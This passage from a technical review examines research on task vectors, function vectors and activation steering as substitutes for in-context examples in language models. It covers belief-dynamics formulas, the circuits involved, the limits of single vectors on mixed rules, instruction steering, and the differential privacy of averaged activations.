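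The injected vector reproduces less of the examples' effect on longer answers. For arithmetic word problems, where the model writes out a solution, accuracy was 22.3% with no examples and 49.7% with them. Injecting only at the first token of the answer gave 20.4%. Fitting the map on every token of the answer and injecting at every token gave 28.6%. When Kwon and colleagues fitted the map on the first token alone but injected it at every token, accuracy fell to 1.6%. MTV could have the same problem if it does repeat its injection at every token of the answer, although its short answers would presumably limit the damage.

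The map copies the effect of examples on a particular model, including the errors. Kwon and colleagues fitted such a map to the outputs of Qwen-2.5-72B and used it in the 7B version, which raised the smaller model's mean accuracy from 73.6% to 80.0%. But on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, the larger model does worse with examples than the smaller one, and the transfer lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%.

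### Examples as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how the effects of examples and an added vector combine. It treats the model as choosing between two hypotheses about how to behave, and defines the model's belief as the probability the model assigns to one of them.

Most of the tests by Bigelow and colleagues are about personas. The prompt asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the model answers yes or no. Up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt already have answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist or a psychopath. With enough of these examples, the model starts answering in character. The researchers also made a steering vector for each persona from contrasting answers and added it to the hidden state at one layer with strength $m$.

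In probability theory, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona and $N$ is the number of examples, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the model's initial leaning, which is strongly negative for a psychopath persona. Each example adds evidence, but later examples add less than early ones, which is why $N$ has the power $1-\alpha$. The steering vector adds $am$ whatever the prompt contains, so it has the same effect as changing $b$. Bigelow and colleagues fit the four constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's behaviour.

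For illustration, let $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so that the evidence from $N$ examples is $\sqrt{N}$. The table shows the resulting probability $p$.

| Examples | Steering against the persona ($m=-1$) | No steering | Steering towards it ($m=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

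Each column is an S-shaped curve when plotted against $\sqrt{N}$. The probability rises slowly, then quickly around 50%, then slowly again. Steering moves the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. The curve crosses 50% where the log odds are zero, at

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example, that takes 16 examples without steering, 4 with steering towards the persona, and 36 with steering against it.

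With Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across five personas. The correlation for the crossing point $N^*$ was 0.97. Results were similar for three other models, including one with 70 billion weights. On a sentiment task with swapped labels, the correlation was 0.96. These are excellent fits for a formula with four constants, although many of the left-out strengths must have been between strengths used in the fit, which makes them easier to predict.

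If the formula is right, a vector can shift the log odds by as much as a specific number of examples. In the case above, a vector of strength 2 adds 4 to the log odds, the same as 16 examples. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over 100 random combinations of examples and question, so the fit doesn't show that the vector and the examples affect the same questions in the same way. The formula also covers only a choice between two behaviours, both of which the model can already produce.

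The vectors Bigelow and colleagues used are also contrastive steering vectors, not averages of the kind MTV injects. The effect was weaker when they recorded the vectors from prompts that contained examples and scaled them to the same length as the vectors from single questions. They have no explanation for this. Very strong steering also broke the pattern, returning answers to 50% even when a long prompt of examples would otherwise have determined them.

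### How separate examples combine

Averaging activations over many prompts makes sense if examples contribute to the task signal roughly independently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this with function vectors, the summed outputs of a few influential attention heads. They computed one vector $v$ for a whole prompt. Then they computed a separate vector $v_i$ for each example by blocking the last token's attention to all the other examples. The vector for the whole prompt turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

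$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights depend on an example's position and were the same for every prompt in a batch. The weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means identical directions. Injecting the sum into bare questions also recovered most of the real vector's accuracy. The tests used short word tasks such as naming capitals, mainly in a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and with 3 to 10 examples. A brief check with 20 examples gave similar results.

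Averaging over prompts therefore continues what these heads already do within a prompt, which helps explain why it works. But it doesn't let examples in different prompts affect one another, and Wang and colleagues found that this interaction matters when some examples are ambiguous. For example, "put → put" fits both the past tense and plain copying, whereas "go → went" fits only the past tense. In ten-example past-tense prompts, the three unambiguous examples received 32% of the influential heads' attention to examples when the examples couldn't attend to each other, and 61% when they could.

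This may be one reason longer prompts improved MTV more than additional prompts did. If two-thirds of the examples are ambiguous, a random prompt of four contains no clear example 20% of the time. The activation from such a prompt may represent the wrong rule, and it is weighted equally in the average. A prompt of 25 examples would almost always contain a clear one.

Longer prompts may also produce a stronger signal. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for attention heads whose output, when projected onto the vocabulary, gives words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head gives "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and another gives "opposite" when the task is to find an antonym. With more examples in the prompt, more of these heads became active and their outputs grew. In 14 of 17 tasks,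 the number of active heads or the size of their outputs correlated with accuracy.

Yang, Li and colleagues also tested whether these heads cause the improvement or only correlate with it. On prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts. Scaling these averages up corrected some of the answers. MTV can't scale its averages up because it injects them at their original size, and SITE can't because its weights are at most 1.

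On average, 73% of the heads that represented a task when the prompt contained examples also represented it when the prompt stated the task in words. Instructions and examples therefore produce partly the same internal signal, at least on simple tasks. This supports the suspicion that a one-sentence instruction would have narrowed SITE's lead over plain prompting.

### Looking up labels in the prompt

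A signal for the task is enough when the model already knows the answers, as it does with capital cities, but not when the labels are arbitrary. If a prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", the model has to get the rule from the examples because it can't have learned it in training.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with three to four billion weights classify text from examples in the prompt, using two classes and up to twelve examples. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers read each example's sentence and write its class, such as "pleasant", into the hidden state of the label that follows. When the model reaches the question, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the question's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match, so the class serves as the attention key and the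 label as the value.

To confirm this, Gao and Gao changed one sentence at a time while keeping its label. They measured the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, which divides the odds of the right label by about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. The model thus matches the question with a class rather than with the most similar individual example.

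The heads that copy the labels do so only when they receive a signal, which the models compute from whether any label in the prompt has appeared more than once. Qwen3-4B found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% with six. Without the signal, the heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The signal is a single direction in the hidden state, and adding it by hand makes the heads attend to the labels.

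A fixed vector could supply such a signal, which might help when labelled examples stay in the prompt. In MTV's flower and bird tests, each prompt contains two photographs with different labels, and Qwen-VL scored close to chance until it received the injection. The same mechanism could explain the improvement, but Gao and Gao studied only text models.

They also tested meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". With these, Qwen3-4B's average margin was 5.40. When the examples swapped the two labels, the margin for the label consistent with the examples was only 0.35. Half the sum of the two margins, 2.87, measures how far the model follows the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures how far it follows the meaning of the words. Nearly half of the 5.40 margin therefore comes from knowledge the model had before it saw any examples.

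### Vectors trained directly

A recorded activation contains only what the model computed. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead start with an arbitrary vector, add it to the last token's hidden state at one layer, and adjust it by gradient descent to make the right answers as probable as possible. They call the result a learned task vector. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 83.5% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with about 37% for function vectors and about 38% for vectors recorded from hidden states. Eight examples in the prompt gave slightly under 80%.

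When the prompt already contained eight examples, adding the learned vector raised accuracy to 84.6%, while adding the function vector lowered it to 74.8%. If Bigelow and colleagues are right, a vector for the right task should have reinforced the examples, so the function vector must have had some other effect as well, or it was too large.

To see how a learned task vector changes the output, Yang, Cho and colleagues followed it through the later layers. Researchers call the two learned matrices that determine what a head passes on, $W_V$ and $W_O$, its output-value circuit. If the vector $\theta$ is part of the last token's hidden state and the head gives that token a weight of $c$, the head's output gains roughly

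$$c\,W_O W_V\,\theta$$

Yang, Cho and colleagues computed $W_O W_V \theta$ for every head after the injection point, added the results and injected the sum in place of the original vector. This recovered much of the improvement in accuracy, so the vector seems to act largely through what the heads pass on. Disabling the 10% of heads that contributed most to the right answer cut accuracy much more than disabling a random 10%. Most of these top contributors are just after the injection point or in the last few layers.

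On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, a single matrix described almost all of the injected vector's effect on the final hidden state. Any such matrix combines a rotation and a stretch. The layers after the injection mostly rotate vectors injected in early layers, until the vectors point towards the words used as labels. They mostly stretch vectors injected in late layers, which already point that way.

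In one check, Yang, Cho and colleagues used the fitted matrix to build a vector that would raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" together. At most layers, it worked about as well as the trained vector, even though it favours neither label and so carries no information about which reviews are positive. For this task, the vector only has to make the model answer with one of the two words, because the model can already tell positive reviews from negative ones. Kwon and colleagues' results support this. When they considered only the two labels' probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B classified 86.8% of SST-2 reviews correctly without any examples or injection.

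This also helps explain why learned task vectors succeed while the fixed vector fails at the final layer. Kwon and colleagues score only the label words, so a vector that raises all the labels equally doesn't improve the score.

### What an average can replace

Some effects of the examples are the same for every question, and an injected average can reproduce these. They include indicating which task to do, setting the form of the answer and making one kind of behaviour generally more likely. For tasks such as sorting reviews or naming capitals, the model may need little else.

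The injected vector can't reproduce the lookup that Gao and Gao describe, because the result of the lookup depends on the question. Averaging a copying head's output over pleasant and unpleasant questions would cancel the difference between "foo" and "bar", and injecting one of STV's cluster centres would favour the same label for every question. Leaving the head's output unchanged doesn't help either, because a prompt without examples has no labels to copy. An average could still carry the rule in some other form for later layers to apply, subject to formal limits on what one vector can express, but that would be a different mechanism from the circuit that Gao and Gao found.

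The model also can't use an average to find the example most like the question, since the average no longer contains individual examples. How much this matters depends on the task. With two classes, the models that Gao and Gao studied didn't seem to use the closest example at all. The heads that Wang and colleagues studied gave more weight to examples that made the task clear, and on most of their ambiguous tasks this preference depended more on the other examples than on the question. But with the 77 intents of Banking77, finding examples of the right class is nearly the same as finding the most similar message. That may be why retrieving one similar example per intent worked slightly better there than using 5,390 random examples.

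An injection can recover part of this without any examples in the prompt if it depends on the question. On DBPedia, which has 14 classes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.0% with no examples, 83.2% with the patched hidden state, 93.4% with the linear task vector and 97.7% with examples in the prompt. The linear map can push questions about athletes towards one label and questions about villages towards another, whereas with a fixed vector the later layers have to make that distinction.

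## Which tasks can a fixed vector not convey?

A fixed vector may not be enough when the right operation changes between questions or the answer needs several different steps. A 2025 theory gives a formal limit on what one vector can express, and later experiments tested vectors on harder tasks.

### The vector as a single example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues propose that an injected task vector works like one example in the prompt. On their account, the model blends the examples it was given into a single artificial one:

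$$x_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors for the input and answer of example $i$, and the $\beta_i$ are weights. This is called the linear combination conjecture.

Dong and colleagues derive it for a much simplified transformer. Its attention is linear, meaning it leaves out the step that makes attention weights positive and sum to one. Its only task is to infer a hidden matrix $W$ from examples of the rule $y = Wx$, with random inputs. They also restrict the weights so that the model handles inputs, answers and positions separately. Under these assumptions, training can settle on a first layer that writes weighted sums of the examples at the arrow tokens.

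A later layer then estimates the rule by adding up one term per example:

$$W' \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a matrix of rank one, so its output is always a multiple of $y_i$. A sum over many different examples can have a higher rank and represent a richer rule. But when a task vector replaces the examples, the sum has only one term, $y_{\mathrm{tv}} x_{\mathrm{tv}}^{\top}$, so every answer is a multiple of $y_{\mathrm{tv}}$, whatever the question.

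Some evidence from real models fits this account. In Llama, the final arrow attends to all the examples' answers at layer 12, just before the layer where injection works best. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors are close to weighted sums of per-example vectors, which also supports the idea that the examples are blended. However, they studied only simple word mappings and left multi-step reasoning as an open question. Neither result shows that the model then uses the blend as an example.

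### A rule that one example cannot determine

Suppose that the rule swaps the two entries of a vector. The examples are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). With both in the prompt, the two terms add up to exactly the right matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Blending the two examples with equal weights gives the single example (½, ½) → (½, ½), whose matrix has ¼ in every position. This matrix maps both questions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to the same answer, (¼, ¼). No other weights make both answers right. For example, putting all the weight on the first example makes the first answer right but turns the second into (0, 0).

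Suppose a rank-one matrix sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Its outputs all lie on one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. One example can therefore convey only two rules of this kind, copying and reversing the sign.

### Tests on mixed rules

To test the prediction, Dong and colleagues combined ordinary tasks with their inverses. For instance, one prompt mixes converting letters to uppercase with converting them to lowercase: "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Using Llama-7B, they compared putting ten examples in the prompt with patching in a hidden state, the method of Hendel and colleagues. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent with the examples, then with the patched vector.

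| Task | Forward | Backward | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small letter to capital | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English to Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present to past tense | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
| Antonyms | 89 / 83 | – | 83 / 73 |
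| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 / 98 |

The letter task is the clearest case. Prompting with examples gives perfect accuracy in all three versions, but accuracy with the vector drops to 55% on the mixed one. With the vector, the model usually gives the right letter but not reliably in the right case. On some other tasks, mixing also hurts ordinary prompting badly. Past-tense accuracy with examples falls from 98% to 52%, so the poor result with the vector on that task is only partly due to the vector.

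Dong and colleagues expected the two exceptions, copying and antonyms, because they treat an antonym as a reversal of sign. This analogy is loose, since words with opposite meanings need not have opposite vectors. Perhaps the model has one operation for finding opposites that works in both directions, but separate operations for converting letters to uppercase and to lowercase. A single vector could then select the operation for opposites, but only one of the two case operations.

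There are also reasons not to apply the proof directly to real models. It would rule out the forward tasks too, because the vectors for 26 different capitals can't all lie on one line, but the task vector reached 91% on those tasks. The trained model evidently supplies much of the mapping itself, which the simplified model can't do because it contains no information about letters.

A real model can also copy the question and then modify the copy, and this changes what rank one can achieve. The swap matrix is a plain copy minus a rank-one matrix:

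$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the simplified model, the place for the answer starts out empty, so there is no copy to modify. The theory helps find tasks on which task vectors fail, but the evidence for these failures comes from the experiments.

On changing grammatical form, Llama-13B scored 85.2% with a vector made from ten examples and 56.2% with one real example in the prompt. On translation, the scores were 73.5% and 57.8%. If the vector acts as an example, it is much better than a randomly chosen one on these tasks, possibly because it blends several examples. On the mixed tasks, both did poorly, with 50.7% for the vector and 44.8% for the real example.

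### Overwriting many heads

Within one layer, the limit on single vectors still applies to MTV and SITE, even though they inject averages into many heads at once. The layer adds its heads' outputs together, and a sum of fixed vectors is also a fixed vector.

The proof doesn't cover injection at several layers, which could convey more than injection at one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so up to 32 different vectors can be added, and the untouched heads bring in information about the question between injections. But this doesn't mean MTV or SITE can convey a mixed rule, because averaging would cancel any signal that is opposite for small letters and capitals. One of STV's cluster centres would keep the signal but give the wrong letter case for half the questions.

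The injection could still work if the model had a general operation for switching case and some head signalled it in the same way for every question. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes something similar for the abstract pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. With no examples in the prompt, one fixed vector roughly replaced a whole stage of the model's processing, even though the right answer was different each time. This worked only when a later stage was available to use the vector. So a fixed vector can produce answers that vary with the question if the model already has a mechanism to compute them.

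Neither Huang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report a test on rules mixed with their inverses. Running SITE on the letter task would take minutes and show whether overwriting many heads helps.

### Three thousand everyday tasks

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that research on function vectors has focused on rules that are easy to infer from examples and on single-token answers. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a much wider collection of tasks in *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They took instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of chatbot requests, and had larger language models write at least 30 examples for each of 3,096 tasks, which include classifying topics, rewriting sentences and generating text.

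For each task, a vector was made from a prompt with seven examples and patched into Llama-3-8B as it answered an eighth question. This was repeated ten times. Since many of the tasks have no single right answer, another language model gave each response two scores from 0 to 10, one for having the right form and one for being correct.

The correctness score, averaged over 1,000 of the tasks, ranged from about 1.6 to 2.8 depending on which layer received the vector, and was highest at layer 15. These scores are low, and Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that task vectors work well on only a small subset of the tasks without further changes. Scores for form were consistently higher than scores for correctness, which suggests that the model often gave the right kind of answer with the wrong content. Injection at layer 15 clearly improved scores for classifying, converting and analysing, while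 scores for editing and describing were about the same at every layer.

Their examples show what the difference can look like:

| Task and question | With the vector | With seven examples |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a sentence about a novel into French | A fluent French sentence | A fluent French sentence |
| Classify "World Cup football results" by topic | "Sports" | "Sports" |
| Make "It's crucial to save water" an imperative | "Save water." | "Save water." |
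| Categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark" | The three words, repeated in different orders | Each word with its category |
| Label the parts of speech in a sentence | The sentence, unchanged | Each word with a label |

The translation is a whole sentence, so a vector can convey some tasks that require long answers. However, the translation began with "Ce livre" ("this book"), while the prompt with examples gave the more accurate "Le roman" ("the novel"). In the last two rows, the model has to alternate between copying an item and labelling it, but with the vector it only copied.

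Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that such tasks consist of subtasks, each with its own vector. They tested this on one task they designed, in which the language model reads a description of a car and has to write the car's colour, city and model in JSON. They compared three conditions on 100 descriptions: no vector, the usual vector at the arrow, and a new vector at each step, taken from the matching point in an example's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token.

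| Next token | No vector | One vector | A vector at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "color" | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| The car's colour | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| The name "city" | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| The car's city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| The name "model" | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| The car's model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

The usual vector made almost no difference. The separate vectors helped at every step, and the results for the values are the most interesting. In one case, the vector came from an example about a green car, and the model correctly wrote "red" for a red one. The vector must have conveyed something like "now give the colour", while the colour itself came from the description. The results for the names are weaker evidence, because the hidden state just before "color" in the example may already contain that word, so copying it could give the model the answer.

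These results support the claim that some tasks need several vectors, but less broadly than the title suggests. The 3,096 tasks show that one vector often fails. Only the car task, which has three fields in a fixed order, shows that several vectors succeed. Tikhonov and colleagues also used a single model throughout, and they acknowledge that using a language model as judge can introduce biases.

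### When the question has a different format

A vector may also depend on the format of the examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, 2026) studied seven relations, including antonyms, categories and past tense, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They made function vectors from each format with the usual method, which finds the attention heads that cause the right answer.

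For the same relation, the vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly orthogonal. Vectors for different relations but the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The format therefore affected the vector's direction far more than the relation did.

They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The two methods chose almost entirely different heads, with between zero and four in common among the top 20 of each, depending on the model.

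Opiełka and colleagues tested the effect of moving a vector between formats, using prompts that mixed three antonym examples with two English-to-French translations. For "salty", the Llama model gave the French translation a higher probability than the antonym "sweet", which got only 2%. They then added antonym vectors, and the table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

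| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open questions | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts conveyed the language as well as the relation. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly conveyed the bracket that comes before an answer letter. These vectors were ten times their natural size, which may have exaggerated such side effects.

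Function vectors can still help outside their own format. In another test, Opiełka and colleagues copied one head's output at a time into scrambled prompts of a different format. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 when its output was copied from multiple choice to open English questions, but by only 0.02 in the opposite direction.

Concept vectors can't replace examples. They had almost no effect on questions given without examples, and seem to work only by strengthening a relation that the prompt already shows. Anyone who wants to remove the examples therefore has to use vectors that depend on format, and should make them from prompts laid out like the final question. Huang and colleagues did this in their tests of MTV, so their results don't measure how much a mismatch in format would hurt performance.

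### Complex instructions and long answers

Park and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may explain why SITE trailed fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, though it still beat a ten-example prompt on both. They did not test SITE on multi-step reasoning or long-context generation. The closest evidence is for the linear task vector, which recovered only a small part of the improvement that examples give on arithmetic word problems.

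A steering vector of constant strength doesn't reproduce how an instruction in the prompt affects a long answer. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's hidden states with and without such an instruction, and found that the instruction changed them a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. When it asked for flattery, for instance, the effect was strongest around sentence boundaries and where the response could turn either towards flattery or away from it.

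They therefore let the strength depend on the hidden state $h$ at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector $v$ is fixed, while $w$ and $b$ determine where to apply it and $\alpha$ sets its overall strength. Training fits $v$, $w$ and $b$ to responses that followed the instruction.

One of their tests used IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check, such as writing without commas or in JSON. The table shows how often, in per cent, four models followed 12 types of formatting instruction. The steered models did not see the instruction.

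| | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

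A constant vector in a single layer did little or nothing, while varying its strength raised scores by more than 40 points. Part of that gap may exist because Heyman and Vandeputte kept $\alpha$ at 1 for both versions, and a constant vector might have done better with a tuned strength. Constant vectors in all layers were much more effective, which is somewhat encouraging for MTV, since it also injects in many layers.

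Prompting beat every form of steering on Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-9B, and the best steering beat prompting on the other two models. Part of the deficit arises because five of the 12 instruction types contain a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the number of sections to write. A vector trained for "write in sections" cannot convey that number. Without those five types, the best steering beat prompting by 10 to 13 points on three of the four models, but was still 7 points behind on Gemma-2-9B, the largest.

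Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the remaining difficulty to steering the hidden state along only one direction in each layer. For several instruction types, training barely brought the steered states closer to those that the written instruction produced. Their vectors were trained for instructions, whereas MTV averages activations over examples, so MTV may not do as well and may fail on different requests.

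### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to use more than one vector. Dong and colleagues tried this on the mixed rules where a single vector had failed, putting a few examples back in the prompt and injecting a different vector at every arrow. With four examples, Llama-13B's accuracy was 67.2% without injection, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with several. The extra vectors added about two points, and the method needs examples in the prompt, which task vectors are meant to remove. The step-by-step vectors for the car task had a far larger effect without any examples. But someone has to know in advance which vector belongs at which point, and a free-prose description of a car would have no such fixed points.

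Ding and colleagues use two trained vectors, a context vector that changes how the model processes the question and a readout vector that gets it to produce an answer. On OK-VQA, the context vector alone made the correct answer rank first among the possible answers for an extra 14% of prompts. However, the model generated the correct answer for only 10.5% of prompts, because its most probable next token was usually not an answer. Using both vectors worked best. This method separates the content of an answer from its form, but Ding and colleagues tested it on ordinary image questions, where one vector already helps.

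Another remedy is to compute a new vector for each question. The linear task vector of Kwon and colleagues does this with a matrix, and *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes generating a vector from each query. In principle this suits mixed rules well, since a lowercase letter could produce a push towards capitals and a capital letter could produce a push towards lowercase. But Kwon and colleagues tested their method on classification and regression, not on mixed rules or structured answers. *Adaptive Task Vectors* presents its method as a way to keep the benefits of choosing examples for each question, which is a different problem. The varying strength in *Steer Like the LLM* would not be enough for mixed rules, because $\lambda$ is never negative, so it can't reverse the vector's direction.

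Injecting at several positions could help with long answers. The learned task vectors of Yang, Cho and colleagues work at arbitrary layers and positions, but their main comparison covers tasks such as sorting film reviews, which a single position handles well. The car task and IFEval are better tests, and on both, the important factor was changing the injection from token to token. MTV may repeat the same average at every token, which would not provide that variation.

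## Can injected averages protect private examples or score a model's answers?

People who query a model with an injected average don't see the examples behind it, but averaging alone doesn't guarantee privacy. Park and colleagues list better privacy among the benefits of sharing vectors instead of raw examples. However, in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Goel, Hu and colleagues attacked ordinary steering vectors and could tell with reasonably high accuracy whether a particular example was used to make one. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a more direct leak in GPT-2 small. After an injection made from examples about capital cities, the model's top answers were capitals from those examples. Gemma 2 did not show this leak.

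Ngong and colleagues give the example of a tax service whose clients' documents contain Social Security numbers and incomes. Their version of MTV adds random noise to the averages, which limits what anyone can learn about a single document by querying the model.

### What the guarantee means

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of a computation. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $O$ of possible results,

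$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure. Ngong and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1 in 100,000 and mostly use $\varepsilon = 1$. Leaving $\delta$ aside, one record can then make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain document was among the examples, nothing they see can justify raising that estimate above 73%.

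A record here is one example, not one person, so if a client has five documents among the examples, the limit for the client as a whole is $\varepsilon = 5$, and the attacker's 50% could rise to over 99%. A service with several documents per client would have to treat each client's documents as one record.

### How the noise is added

Ngong and colleagues first divide the examples into non-overlapping groups. In the VizWiz tests, they used 100 groups of nine. They then give the model each group as one prompt and record the model's activations as in MTV.

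They then clip the activations layer by layer. In Qwen-VL, a layer's 32 heads together produce a vector of 4,096 numbers. If this vector is longer than a limit $C$, they shrink it to length $C$, and otherwise they leave it alone. With $C = 1$, they divide a vector of length 4 by 4.

Clipping limits how far one group can move the average. Each of the 32 layers contributes a length of at most 1, so the activations of one group have a total length of at most $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.66. Averaging over 100 groups divides this by 100. The result is the sensitivity,

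$$\Delta = \frac{\sqrt{32}\times 1}{100} \approx 0.057$$

Finally, they add an independent random number to every entry of the average, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} \approx 0.057 \times 4.85 \approx 0.27$$

In practice they use a tighter calculation, which gives about 0.21. They add the noise only once, and anything later computed from the noisy average is also private, so the model can answer any number of questions without weakening the guarantee. Earlier methods for private ICL work with text tokens, and their privacy loss grows with the number of examples or the length of the output.

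The sensitivity that Ngong and colleagues use may be too low by a factor of two. They define privacy in terms of changing a record, and replacing one record could in the worst case reverse the direction of its group's activation, which is a change of length 2 rather than 1. Goel and colleagues include this factor of two for their own clipped averages. If Ngong and colleagues need it too, their stated $\varepsilon$ of 1 is really a little over 2. Doubling the noise would fix the problem.

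The choice of heads can also reveal something about private examples, which choosing the heads on public data avoids. According to the paper's main text, this public data comes from the benchmark's own validation set. But according to the appendix, the heads for VizWiz were chosen on VQAv2, and the heads for each of two medical benchmarks were chosen on the other. If the appendix is right, these results also test whether heads transfer between datasets.

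Without public data, Ngong and colleagues run the REINFORCE search on the private examples, sample 2,000 masks from the result and keep the 12 most frequent. They score these on private examples, add noise to the scores and pick the best. But the search has no privacy protection, so a single private example could affect which 12 masks are available. The proof treats the 12 masks as fixed, so the privacy guarantee for this version is incomplete.

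### Accuracy with the noise

At $\varepsilon = 1$, with heads chosen using public data, Qwen-VL scored 50.4% on VizWiz, compared with 54.6% for MTV without privacy and about 35% with no examples. Ngong and colleagues describe this as keeping 92% of MTV's performance, but that figure includes the model's score without examples. The private version keeps 78% of MTV's improvement over that score, which is still a good result.

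In some tests, adding noise raised accuracy. Qwen-VL gained 19 points on Flowers, and Idefics2 scored 59.0% on VizWiz with privacy and 56.5% without. Ngong and colleagues suggest that clipping removes extreme activations and that noise has a smoothing effect.

The private version failed with Idefics2 on both medical benchmarks, which contain questions about radiology and pathology images. This matters because hospitals are among the most likely users of a private method. The version without public data also needed weaker privacy to give stable results, typically an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.

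### How much of the average survives

A standard deviation of 0.27 seems small next to an average whose length can be 1. But the noise affects all 4,096 numbers in a layer, so its typical length is

$$\sigma\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.27 \times 64 \approx 17.5$$

or about 13.5 with the tighter calculation. Since clipping limits the average to length 1 in each layer, the noise is at least 13 times as long. Injecting into only some heads doesn't help much, because it leaves out signal and noise alike. What the model receives is mostly a random vector, nearly at right angles to the average it is supposed to convey.

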